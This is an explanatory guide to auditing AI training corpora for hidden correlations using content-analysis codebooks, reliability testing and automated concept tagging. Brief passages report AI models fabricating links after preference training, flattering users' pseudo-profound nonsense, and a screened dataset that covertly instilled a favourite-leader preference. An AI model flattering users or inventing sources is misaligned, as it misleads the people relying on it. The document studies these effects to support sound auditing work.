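# Auditing training corpora for hidden correlations with systematic content coding

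## What a corpus audit looks for and what content analysis offers

A corpus audit systematically examines the text that developers use to train an AI model for properties that could affect the model. For example, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million web images with their captions. Among images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, people whom the paper's classifier labelled Middle Eastern made up about three times their usual share. There is no sign that anyone intended this correlation, but a model that learns which words go with which pictures could pick it up.

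Auditors can now look for such associations on a very large scale because machines do the labelling. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a release of 14.9 million web documents tagged with 16,790 concepts, which makes about 141 million possible pairs of concepts to check. Social scientists were labelling texts by rule and counting the labels long before language models existed. They call this content analysis, and the standards they developed for it are directly relevant to judging whether an audit is credible.

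### Three kinds of training data

Developers train a language model in stages, and a correlation takes a different form in the data of each stage.

Pretraining text consists of ordinary documents such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in full. Two things are correlated here if they appear together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Suppose a nationality appears in 2% of documents and crime in 5%. If the two were independent, 0.1% of documents would contain both. If the auditor finds both in 0.3%, they occur together three times as often as expected, which is called a lift of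 3.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts, each with a response that the model learns to reproduce. The SFT stage in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo recipe, has 2.1 million examples from many separate datasets, including 302,406 from the chat collection WildChat and 186,345 on Python algorithms. An audit looks for features of the prompt that predict features of the response that the task does not call for. For example, a stock phrase like "I hope it is correct" might end the answers to one kind of question and hardly any others. Such correlations are likely because the data comes from so many sources. Ettinger and colleagues generated their examples of searching the scientific literature with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, and their web-search examples with one built on GPT-5. Any verbal habit peculiar to either model would therefore be correlated with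 a subject in the data.

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without a separate reward model. Training tends to strengthen features that are more common in the chosen responses, whether or not anyone meant to reward them, and has little effect on features that are equally common in both. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trace the problem to the reward, a single number that has to represent helpfulness, honesty and safety at once and so also reflects whatever happens to correlate with them. The way developers build the pairs can add to the problem. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired chosen responses with rejected ones from a weaker model, so every systematic difference between the two sources correlates with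 the label.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, an account of the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire, covers about 260,000 pairs from Dolci, the Olmo preference data. One cluster of prompts consisted of requests for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model answered such requests with many more links, almost all of them invented.

### Four things an audit can find

The word "bias" covers several findings that need different evidence and have different remedies.

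An auditor can identify harmful content by reading a single text. Girrbach and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Birhane and colleagues, who found significant amounts of hateful content in the text of LAION-400M and its larger successor, LAION-2B. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen response complies with a dangerous request framed as fiction, while the rejected response refuses. The auditor identifies and counts such texts, and a developer can then remove them.

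A harmful association is harder to see when the contents themselves are harmless. A caption that reports an arrest is unobjectionable, and so is a photograph of a man in Amman. The harm comes from how often crime words appear with people of one appearance, so a filter that judges captions one at a time will miss it. In LAION-400M, the share of Middle Eastern-looking people rose by 206% among images with crime captions and that of Black people by 51%, while the shares of White and East Asian people each fell by 22%. These figures depend on a classifier that infers ethnicity from appearance, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier. Girrbach and colleagues also noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If the ethnicity classifier relied on uniforms or weapons, the measured association would be inflated.

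A spurious correlation helps a model predict its training data without reflecting the relation that developers want it to learn. Nothing offensive need be involved. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, wrote 21,606 synthetic examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on them. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed facts correctly 94% of the time when the pattern matched the subject, but only 40% of the time when the fact came in another subject's pattern. Swapping key words for antonyms, which wrecks the meaning and keeps the pattern, left accuracy at 93%. (Random words in the same pattern did bring it down, to 13%.)

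Shaib and colleagues call a pattern *t* spuriously predictive in a domain *d* when P(*t* | *d*) is significantly larger than P(*t*), meaning the pattern is much more frequent in the domain than in the whole dataset. An auditor can compute both probabilities, but sensible regularities would also meet this criterion, such as questions about places often beginning with "where". So someone still has to decide whether the model should rely on each association.

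Some correlations are accurate, but developers still do not want a model to act on them. Girrbach and colleagues found that descriptions of Middle Eastern-looking men were strongly associated with firearms and the military, and those of Southeast Asian-looking people with markets and food. They remark that such associations "may reflect existing conditions". Photographs from a region at war will show many soldiers, but a developer may not want a model to predict a weapon whenever it processes a picture of someone from there. Counts alone cannot distinguish this kind of correlation from a harmful association, and one finding can easily be both. To work out how much of the 206% reflects real conditions, an auditor would need reliable figures on crime or on news coverage, which are not in the captions. Choosing a remedy is also difficult, because rebalancing the text may make it a less accurate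 record.

### Content analysis

Content analysis is a method of assigning texts to categories by explicit, repeatable rules and analysing the resulting counts. It goes back at least to the late nineteenth century, when analysts measured how many newspaper columns a subject received. Franzosi notes in *Content Analysis* that Bernard Berelson wrote the first general textbook, published in 1952. Berelson wanted the method to be objective, systematic and quantitative, and limited it to describing "the manifest content of communication".

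Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook first came out in 1980, emphasized inference instead. AcaWiki's *Content analysis* quotes the 2004 edition, in which he defined content analysis as a technique for drawing replicable and valid inferences from texts to the contexts of their use. In his view, texts have no qualities independent of a reader.

A corpus audit involves both description and inference. Counting crime words in captions is description in Berelson's sense. Predicting that a model will learn to associate a group with crime is an inference from the text to a context of use. That context is unusual because the "reader" is a training process, which may miss regularities that are obvious to any person or pick up ones that no person would notice.

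Manifest content is what anyone can read off the surface, such as a web address or a particular word. Latent content, such as flattery or condescension, takes interpretation. The distinction is not firm, because even when a word is easy to find, a reader has to judge how it is being used. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models fell into the habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. When OpenAI's staff searched their training data for animal words, they judged "raccoon" and "pigeon" to be part of the habit but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

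The procedure has changed little. GAO's *Content Analysis* (1996), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, covers selecting the material, planning the analysis, coding, ensuring reliability and analysing the data. The invented links can illustrate each step. Suppose an auditor suspects that, when the topic is sensitive, chosen responses in Dolci contain links more often than rejected ones.

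1. **Define the unit**, the piece of text that receives a code. Here it might be the prompt with one of its two responses. In other audits it is a document, a chunk or a sentence, and the choice affects the result, because two concepts can share a long document and never share a sentence.
2. **Write the codes.** A code is a category that coders assign to a unit, such as "response gives a web address as a source". The codebook is the written instrument that defines each code, with examples and rules for inclusion and exclusion. Does the bare name of a website count? Does an address inside a piece of computer code?
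3. **Sample.** The auditor chooses which of the pairs to code, in a way that lets the result stand for the rest.
4. **Code.** At least two people apply the codebook to the same units without consulting each other.
5. **Test reliability**, the degree to which independent coders, or repeated codings, give the same codes to the same units. Researchers report it as a coefficient that allows for chance agreement.
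6. **Analyse.** Only now does the auditor compare the frequency of links on the two sides.

The order of the last two steps matters because, as Krippendorff explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, researchers cannot be certain what they are analysing if their data are unreliable. GAO likewise puts estimating reliability before counting codes and finding associations.

Reliability does not guarantee validity, the degree to which codes capture the intended concept. Two coders could agree on every link in Dolci, but the link count would still be worthless as a measure of well-sourced answers, since a link can look authoritative and lead nowhere. A machine tagger raises the same concern on a larger scale, because it can make the same mistake with perfect consistency.

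### Why audit before training

The main argument for auditing the data before training, rather than testing the model afterwards, is cost. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. Roughly 47 of those days went on pretraining and the two shorter stages that extend it, and nine on everything afterwards. Fixing a fault in the preference data would therefore mean repeating part of the last nine days' work, while a fault in the pretraining text could mean starting again. This makes the economic case for an early audit strongest for the pretraining data, which also has the most text to audit.

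ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows what happens when the cause of a pattern is found late. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, when its staff found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 2.75 times as often as it had before GPT-5.1 came out. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training on SFT data that contained many more goblins, and OpenAI had to resort to an instruction in its coding tool's prompt. Searching the data beforehand would have found the word, but it is doubtful that anyone would have put goblins in a codebook.

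Tests of a finished model are also limited to what somebody thought to test. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make models more sycophantic, but its standard tests showed roughly no change. The analysis of the data pointed to a narrow exception, in which the trained model praised users who sent it pseudo-profound nonsense about physics. Testing can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but researchers who also have the individual chosen and rejected responses can trace the change to particular examples and try altering them (Ai2, 2026). Goodfire sells tools for this work, so its enthusiasm deserves some discount, but access to the data helps whichever method researchers use.

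However, an audit shows only what the data contain, and a model may not learn the same associations. For gender, the associations in LAION-400M predict model bias fairly well. Across a large set of social categories, Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in two families of image models from how often each category occurred with pictures of women or men. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether the models learned the crime association. In medicine, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that the model's association ran in the opposite direction to its corpus in 7 of 12 comparisons. For instance, the word "refused" was more frequent for Black patients in the corpus, yet the model gave it a lower probability for them. Twelve comparisons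 are few, but in them the corpus predicted the direction of the model's association about as well as chance.

An audit can also find nothing wrong with a dataset that greatly changes the model trained on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened for any apparent connection with Ronald Reagan. The model then named Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. A keyword check and a language model judging the data's meaning had both predicted no effect. Wang and colleagues built the dataset to have this effect, so the result is little guide to how often ordinary data behave this way.

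In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), auditors read a fine-tuning dataset and predict what it will do to a model, and "nothing" can be a correct answer. A judge can then compare the prediction with the behaviour the data instilled. Someone auditing a real corpus before training has no such behaviour to compare against. What must be true of an audit for its findings to be believable, including a finding of nothing?

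## Writing a codebook that people and language models can both follow

An auditor who reports that a nationality appears beside crime three times as often as expected has already decided what counts as crime and as a mention of the nationality. Others can't judge the figure without knowing those decisions, which in content analysis belong in the codebook. Language models have made it easy to skip writing them down, because a model will label millions of texts when given only the word "crime".

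*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares how four working codebooks define a protest. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum and includes violent protests. ACLED also leaves out labour strikes, which the other two codebooks include. A sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows can therefore be coded as a protest in one dataset and not in another, with both codings correct under their own codebooks.

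Researchers used to have to settle such points because human coders would ask, during a pilot round, whether strikes count or how many people must be present. A language model returns a plausible label even when the codebook is unclear, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". They simulated the consequences using a codebook that did not mention violence and data in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome while violent ones sharply lowered it. The estimated effect of protest was wrong even after a statistical correction based on 1,000 human labels, because the humans had used the same incomplete codebook. With a more accurate model, the estimates varied less but still centered on the wrong value. An audit would have a similar problem if its "crime" code covered victims as well as perpetrators, because a nationality that appeared mostly among the victims would seem to be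 portrayed as criminal.

### The parts of an entry

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) propose a format that both people and models can read. Each entry has a label, a one-sentence definition, a clarification of what else to include, a negative clarification of what to leave out, and positive and negative examples with explanations. They measured the benefit with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels for a class that match the human labels) and recall (the share of the human-labelled cases that the model finds). Rewriting the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook in this format raised a small Llama model's F1 from 0.48 to 0.61. Rewriting a 142-category codebook for party manifestos made little difference.

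An audit code also needs a unit and rulings on borderline cases. A full entry might look like this:

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Crime attributed to a nationality |
| Unit | One paragraph. Coders may read the paragraph before it to work out who "he" or "they" are, but nothing else. |
| Definition | The paragraph presents one or more people of a named nationality as having committed a crime or as inclined to commit crime. |
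| Include | Suspicions, arrests and charges as well as convictions. Claims about a whole nationality as well as reports about one person. Nationality may appear as an adjective ("a Norwegian man") or a country of origin ("a man from Norway"). |
| Exclude | Paragraphs where the nationality belongs only to a victim, witness, police force or court, or where a country is only the place of the crime. Acts of governments and armies, which have their own code. |
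| Positive example | "Police charged two Norwegian men with stealing copper cable." The suspects have a named nationality. |
| Negative example | "Thieves robbed a Norwegian tourist outside the station." The nationality is the victim's. |
| Borderline cases | The paragraph quotes a claim that Norwegians are thieves in order to reject it: apply, and add the code "claim rejected". A Norwegian smuggler in a novel: apply. An ethnic or religious group with no nationality: do not apply. A finding that Norwegians commit few burglaries: do not apply. |

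Some of these rulings depend on the purpose of the audit. A model might learn an association even from text that condemns it, so the entry counts rejected claims. A researcher studying journalists' attitudes would probably exclude them. One weakness of the entry is that it gives the same code to a claim about all Norwegians and the arrest of two of them. An auditor who wants to know which kind of statement accounts for a correlation should split the code in two.

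Exclusion rules work best when they name the neighbouring code. In Halterman and Keith's example, a model could label a drone strike as an assassination if its prompt contains only the assassination entry and doesn't mention the codebook's separate class for drone strikes. This can happen whenever a model checks one concept at a time. However, longer entries make prompts longer, and models tend to follow long prompts less well than short ones.

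### From first draft to finished codebook

Researchers can develop codes deductively, from a theory, an earlier codebook or a specific worry, or inductively, by reading a sample of the texts and forming codes from whatever recurs. The *Codebook for Discursive Actor Attribution Analysis* by Roose, Kousis and colleagues (2015, version 11.0) was developed deductively, mainly from the codebooks of two previous projects. An auditor worried that a corpus links nationality with crime would also work deductively. Finding ChatGPT's goblins before training would have required inductive reading of a sample that included some goblins. Deductive codes miss whatever nobody suspected, and inductive codes depend on the sample and on who read it, so it makes sense to use both.

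Either way, the first draft needs a pilot. Suppose two coders independently apply the entry above to 50 paragraphs, using a draft that does not yet mention police forces. They disagree about "Norwegian police arrested a man in Bergen" and find that one of them was counting any nationality in the sentence. They add police forces to the exclusion rule and then code 50 new paragraphs. The coders remember what they decided about the old paragraphs, so agreement on those would not show that the written rule is clear.

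Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for when a codebook is complete enough. Experts in the subject should agree that it covers everything that determines whether a text belongs in a class. And two experts working independently with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly.

The second standard is hard to meet because coders who discuss their disagreements develop conventions that they don't write into the codebook. For example, the political scientist Tom Hunter assembled more than 6,000 statements that heads of government made to their national media about European Union summits between 2005 and 2018, according to PoliSciData's *Why Leaders Credit the EU*. His codebook has four classes: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame, and merely describing. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) notes that Hunter reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds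 of coder training and revision (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Independent coders who applied the released codebook reached only about 0.43. Differences between the coders may explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that training and discussion had settled questions that the codebook leaves open.

Like the independent coders, a language model has only the codebook's text to work from, and often no codebook is available. Most of the political science studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates never published one. GPT-5.5 drafted a codebook from each article, and the researchers checked every component against the article. This can recover the rules that the article describes, but not anything the coders agreed among themselves but didn't report.

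### Finding out whether the codebook is at fault

When a model disagrees with human labels, Tai and Li check whether the codebook caused the disagreement before trying to improve the prompt or the model. Their procedure audits a codebook rather than a corpus, in five steps: screen the classes, locate the errors, attribute them to a source, revise the codebook, and test the revision on texts not used in the diagnosis. They tried it on Hunter's codebook and on BFRS, which sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve classes.

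In the screening step, the open model Llama-3.3-70B coded 573 BFRS reports that already had human labels. A class goes forward for review if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the widest gap between precision and recall. High precision with low recall means the model uses the class too rarely, and the reverse means it uses the class too often. OTHER, the class for events that fit nowhere else, had the lowest F1, at 0.40. The class for attacks by government forces on civilians had the widest gap, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46.

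A confusion matrix counts how often the model gives one label to texts that humans gave another, which shows which labels the model confuses. The model had labelled 30% of the reports that humans labelled OTHER as assassinations.

Attribution takes human judgement. A reviewer reads five to ten of the affected texts beside the codebook and chooses among four explanations:

- The model broke a clear rule.
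- The human labels are wrong or inconsistent.
- The codebook is unclear in a way that rewording can fix.
- The codebook never settled the question, so a new rule would change the concept itself and needs an expert's decision.

Only the third explanation leads to a revision, and only if the same fault turns up in most of the texts reviewed. Tai and Li found two such faults in BFRS. The OTHER entry mostly described what the class was not, so they gave it two positive conditions. A clarification under ASSASSINATION covered any body found with bullet wounds, even without evidence that someone had targeted the victim, so they added a targeting requirement.

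They did not reword the entry on attacks against civilians because the human labels for it were inconsistent. Human coders labeled one report of police destroying militants' hideouts as an attack on civilians, but labeled a very similar report about helicopter gunships as an attack on combatants. Rewording the entry to fit such labels might have raised the score without improving the measurement.

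The problem in Hunter's codebook was the DESCRIPTIVE class. The model put 70 statements in it, but humans had placed 29 of those in other classes. One clarification assigned statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do to DESCRIPTIVE, but the general guidance allowed leaders to claim or share credit for future actions. Under the revised codebook, the class depends on whether a statement credits a specific actor, regardless of tense.

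The held-out results, on 1,045 BFRS reports and 321 statements about summits, were as follows:

| Codebook and class | F1, original | F1, revised | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS: OTHER | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.106 (0.031 to 0.185) |
| BFRS: ASSASSINATION | 0.746 | 0.779 | +0.033 (−0.027 to 0.088) |
| BFRS: RIOT (not edited) | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.046 (0.005 to 0.090) |
| BFRS: average of all classes | 0.731 | 0.734 | +0.003 (−0.011 to 0.017) |
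| Summits: sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 | +0.064 (0.017 to 0.115) |
| Summits: claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 | +0.038 (0.000 to 0.079) |
| Summits: DESCRIPTIVE | 0.623 | 0.605 | −0.018 (−0.063 to 0.023) |
| Summits: average of all classes | 0.651 | 0.679 | +0.029 (0.000 to 0.060) |

The revisions mostly fixed the problems they targeted. RIOT improved even though its entry was not edited, because the old OTHER entry had led the model to put riots in that category. The BFRS average hardly changed, partly because recall for attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26. These scores measure only how well a model reproduces the existing labels. Tai and Li did not have people apply the revised codebooks, so it is unclear whether the new wording would bring outside coders closer to Hunter's 0.78.

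A codebook revision that helps one model can hurt another. The BFRS changes also helped Gemma-4-31B, but the change to DESCRIPTIVE did not give Gemma the same held-out gains. When Tai and Li based a different revision on Gemma's errors, Gemma's F1 for sharing credit rose by 0.044 and Llama's fell by 0.029. An auditor should therefore test the final wording on the model that will do the tagging.

As a rule of thumb, Tai and Li also suggest that that test include about 8/*p* texts from the class in question, where *p* is the share of those texts that show the error. Suppose the revision corrects *d* of *n* texts and introduces no new errors. The improvement is *d*/*n* and its standard error is roughly √*d*/*n*, so the improvement is about √*d* standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level requires about 2.8 standard errors, so *d* must be about 8. If the error affects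 8% of a class, the test needs around 100 texts from that class. It needs more if the revision also introduces new errors.

### Whether the model follows the definition

A model can agree with human coders without using the codebook, because it can often guess the right label from the name of the class. In one case that Halterman and Keith examined, an event was a demonstration under the codebook's definitions, but a small Mistral model labelled it a rally, apparently because the word "rally" was in the first sentence.

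They propose several tests for this. The easiest needs no human labels. The auditor shuffles the entries and checks whether the model's answers change. All four models they tested were sensitive to the order. In another test, the auditor adds a rule that a class does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the class only when both are present. Two small models from the Llama and Mistral families did poorly on this test.

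Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether a model follows a label's name or its definition. They moved each definition, unchanged, to a different label, so the definition of a riot might appear under TERRORISM. A model that follows the codebook should then label a clash between two crowds TERRORISM. If it answers RIOT, it is using the label's original meaning. They tested Mistral-7B with ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen label would match the definition.

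| Dataset (number of labels) | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| BFRS (12) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the definitions about as often as it would have by guessing. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did better on the first two datasets, following the definition in 24.5% of cases on each, but it never did so on the manifestos. (That test used one rearrangement and 200 documents per dataset.)

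Fine-tuning on human-coded examples raised ordinary accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset that Mishra and colleagues tried, but it also made the models keep to the original labels more often, by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the definition rose reliably in only one combination, by 1.96 points, and it fell for both models on the US protests dataset. If an auditor fine-tunes a tagger and later revises a definition, the tagger may therefore still apply the old one.

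The swap is an unusual instruction, and a person might also make mistakes when told to label a riot TERRORISM. Audits usually use a familiar label with a slightly different boundary, which the swap does not test. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) come closer to testing this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They gave nine models definitions of toxic language that belonged to other datasets, such as a definition of hate speech for a dataset about abuse in online games. The models' answers shifted toward the wrong definition, but the confidence they reported did not fall. Adding the right definition, examples or an automatically improved prompt fixed only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the task.

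Class names can help or hurt a model's coding. When Tai and Li replaced the BFRS class names with codes such as L001, Llama's F1 for OTHER fell from 0.40 to 0.24, but for RIOT it rose from 0.67 to 0.80. An auditor whose definition differs from everyday usage might be better off choosing an unfamiliar name. As a further check, Casanova and colleagues suggest asking the model to explain the concept in its own words and measuring how close its answer is to the codebook's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to code more accurately, although the relationship was moderate (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets).

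Examples had more influence than definitions in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues. When they swapped all the definitions but kept the original labels on the examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new definitions was at most 0.025 on every dataset. When they relabelled the examples to match, it was between 0.49 and 0.70. Anyone who revises a definition should therefore recheck every example that goes with it. Much of the examples' benefit came from their labels, though. On BFRS, simply taking the most common label among the 20 most similar examples gave 93% of the gain in test accuracy that the full prompt got from those examples.

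These tests mostly used small open models, and even the largest were well behind the frontier of late 2026. Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass their results quickly. Findings on ordinary coding tasks are more favourable. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, found that model coding differed from research assistants' coding no more than the assistants' coding differed from the original. But such agreement does not show that a model used the definitions. Similarly, in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), fuller codebooks for political events improved open models' accuracy without ensuring that they followed the rules. An auditor can find out whether a particular tagger uses the definitions by running the swap and elephant tests on a few hundred labelled texts.

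### Codebooks that language models write

Writing full entries for all 16,790 concepts in the FineWeb Concept Atlas would take one person about eight years at an hour per entry, so it is natural to ask models to write them.

Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, propose an eight-step framework for checking how much the coding results depend on which model writes the codebook. The auditor (1) fixes the texts and units, (2) gives every model the same sample, (3) has each model write a codebook, (4) adds one codebook for all the models to share, (5) has every model code the whole corpus several times with both its own codebook and the shared one, (6) compares the codebooks' structure and the agreement between runs and between models, (7) measures how evenly the labels spread across the codes, and (8) documents the differences and identifies those that need human review.

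They tried this on 668 interviews from one organisation, divided into 13,166 short passages and six themes. Eight models each read 15 interviews per theme and wrote a codebook. The prompt asked for a definition, an inclusion rule, an exclusion rule and an example for every code, and banned catch-all codes. (The researchers added a single OTHER code themselves.)

The 48 codebooks differed a good deal. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 15 codes per theme, and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, stress and protected time. GPT-4.1 had three broader codes, so an analyst using them could not count complaints about long hours separately. The models also differed in which codes they treated as scales, such as low to high satisfaction. For one theme, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated 15 of its 16 codes as scales, compared with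 none of DeepSeek v4-pro's 27. However, each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of these differences may be chance variation that would also appear between two codebooks by the same model.

This experiment also gives some evidence on how more recent models apply a codebook. Repeated runs of one model with its own codebook agreed well, with average alphas ranging from 0.76 for DeepSeek to 0.92 for Claude Fable 5. When all eight models applied the same codebook, written by Opus, agreement between them averaged about 0.69. So even fairly recent models apply the same written rules somewhat differently, and running one model several times would not reveal these differences. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding for comparison, so they cannot tell which model, if any, applied the codebook correctly.

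Models can now draft codebooks, although Halterman and Keith wrote in 2024 that preparing one "cannot be bypassed or automated". A model may also produce borderline cases that a person would have missed. But a tidy draft may make researchers too confident that it is complete, a risk that Halterman and Keith raise and regard as an open question. For a large audit, a reasonable compromise is to let a model draft every entry and have people check the entries behind any finding the auditor plans to report. Those people still have to decide which distinctions matter. For example, a model can identify paragraphs that quote a stereotype in order to reject it, but whether to count them depends on what the auditor wants to know about the model that will be trained on them.

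## How automated concept tagging works

Large tagging systems rarely start from a full codebook, because their builders want to cover thousands of concepts or label trillions of tokens. Instead, they use concept tags, which are labels that a machine attaches to a text to mark a concept as present, whether or not the concept has a written definition. Some developers let a language model invent tags and then merge similar ones. Others take tags from a language model's internal activations, or write a short list of categories and train a small classifier to apply it.

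### Free tags merged into a library

The company Guide Labs builds language models whose predictions pass through named concepts, so it needed training text marked with those concepts. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes the tagging system it built for this, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

Atlas begins with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. It joins consecutive sentences until they reach about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code), which gives 44 million chunks. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, then fills in a short form for each chunk. For web text, the form has fields for the main subject, the purpose, the tone and minor details. Mistral produces 10 to 15 tags per chunk, without a list of tags to choose from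 or any definitions.

Guide Labs chose Mistral largely because it reliably followed the required output format. The Phi models got stuck repeating text, and Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. With 44 million chunks to tag, even a 1% failure rate would have meant 440,000 failed chunks.

One of the published examples is a chunk about a Mesopotamian myth, in which the farmer Enkimdu and the god Dumuzi compete to marry the goddess Inanna. Five of its tags ended up as these concepts:

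| Tag from Mistral | Concept in the library |
|---|---|
| mythology | Mythological narratives |
| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies |
| god-relationships | Divine being classifications |
| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures |
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes |

Across all the chunks, Mistral produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them different. Atlas turns these into a library of concepts in five steps:

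1. **Embed the tags.** A small model converts each different tag into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that tags with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. **Cluster them.** A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the tags into 80,000 groups.
3. **Discard incoherent clusters.** Mistral scores samples of tags from each cluster for coherence, from 1 to 10. A cluster needs at least 9 for the tags nearest its centre, 8 for randomly chosen tags and 7 for those farthest out. This removes 17,443 clusters and leaves 62,557.
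4. **Name the rest.** Mistral receives 50 to 100 tags from each cluster and writes a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
5. **Merge near-duplicates.** Atlas embeds the names and descriptions, groups the ones that are very similar, and has a language model write a new name for each group. The first round leaves about 39,000 concepts and later rounds about 33,600.

Each step can move a label further from the text. The tag "goddess-suitors" refers to Enkimdu and Dumuzi, but it became "Divine Feminine Figures". An auditor counting that concept to study how a corpus portrays goddesses would therefore include a passage mostly about two male rivals. Each tag also maps to a single concept, regardless of the text it came from. In another example, the tag "theoretical-analysis" on an astronomy passage became "Mathematical modeling". If Mistral gave the same tag to an essay on *Hamlet*,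 that essay would also be labeled "Mathematical modeling".

The 17,443 rejected clusters were discarded, so their tags don't lead to any concept. Merging clusters can also erase a distinction that an audit depends on, because tags with similar wording can have different meanings. For example, "crime victims" and "crime suspects" might well be close enough to merge.

Running Mistral on a whole training corpus would be slow, so Guide Labs used Mistral's labels to train a much smaller tagger, built on an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters. Guide Labs trained it on about 2.3 million chunks, chosen to include enough examples of rare concepts. The tagger converts a chunk into an embedding, compares it with a learned embedding for each concept, and assigns the concepts that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number. Guide Labs ran it on about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

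The tagger also assigns labels from three short lists that Guide Labs wrote: about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 labels relevant to alignment. An audit of nationality and crime might therefore use a human-written label for nationality and a cluster named by a model for crime.

The labels become less relevant at each step. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Mistral's raw tags averaged 3.62, the concepts they were turned into averaged 3.50, and the small tagger's labels on new chunks averaged 2.94. On small samples, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the model did. The 97% success rate in the earlier account counts any score of 2 or more as a success and uses chunks the tagger was trained on, so it is not a test of reliability.

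Guide Labs tested the concept names separately. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept, without seeing the concept's name. Across 100 concepts, 55% of their responses rated the words as forming a recognisable concept and 17% as noise. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words, giving the Atlas names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. Mistral seems to be good at naming clusters, but a well-named concept can still be attached to the wrong chunks.

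### What a missing tag means

If Atlas gives a paragraph no tag for crime, crime may still be present. Mistral was not prompted to check for crime specifically, so its labels can't show that crime is absent. It may have used its 10 to 15 tags on other things, or its tag for crime may have fallen into a discarded cluster. The small tagger may have scored crime just below the threshold, or the paragraph may already have had the maximum number of tags. The last possibility is a problem for an audit of correlations, because a concept can go untagged precisely because others are present.

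In Atlas, "not tagged" means only that a concept's status is unknown. A missing crime tag, for example, does not mean that crime was judged absent. A human coder who applies a codebook, by contrast, considers each code for each unit and can record a "no".

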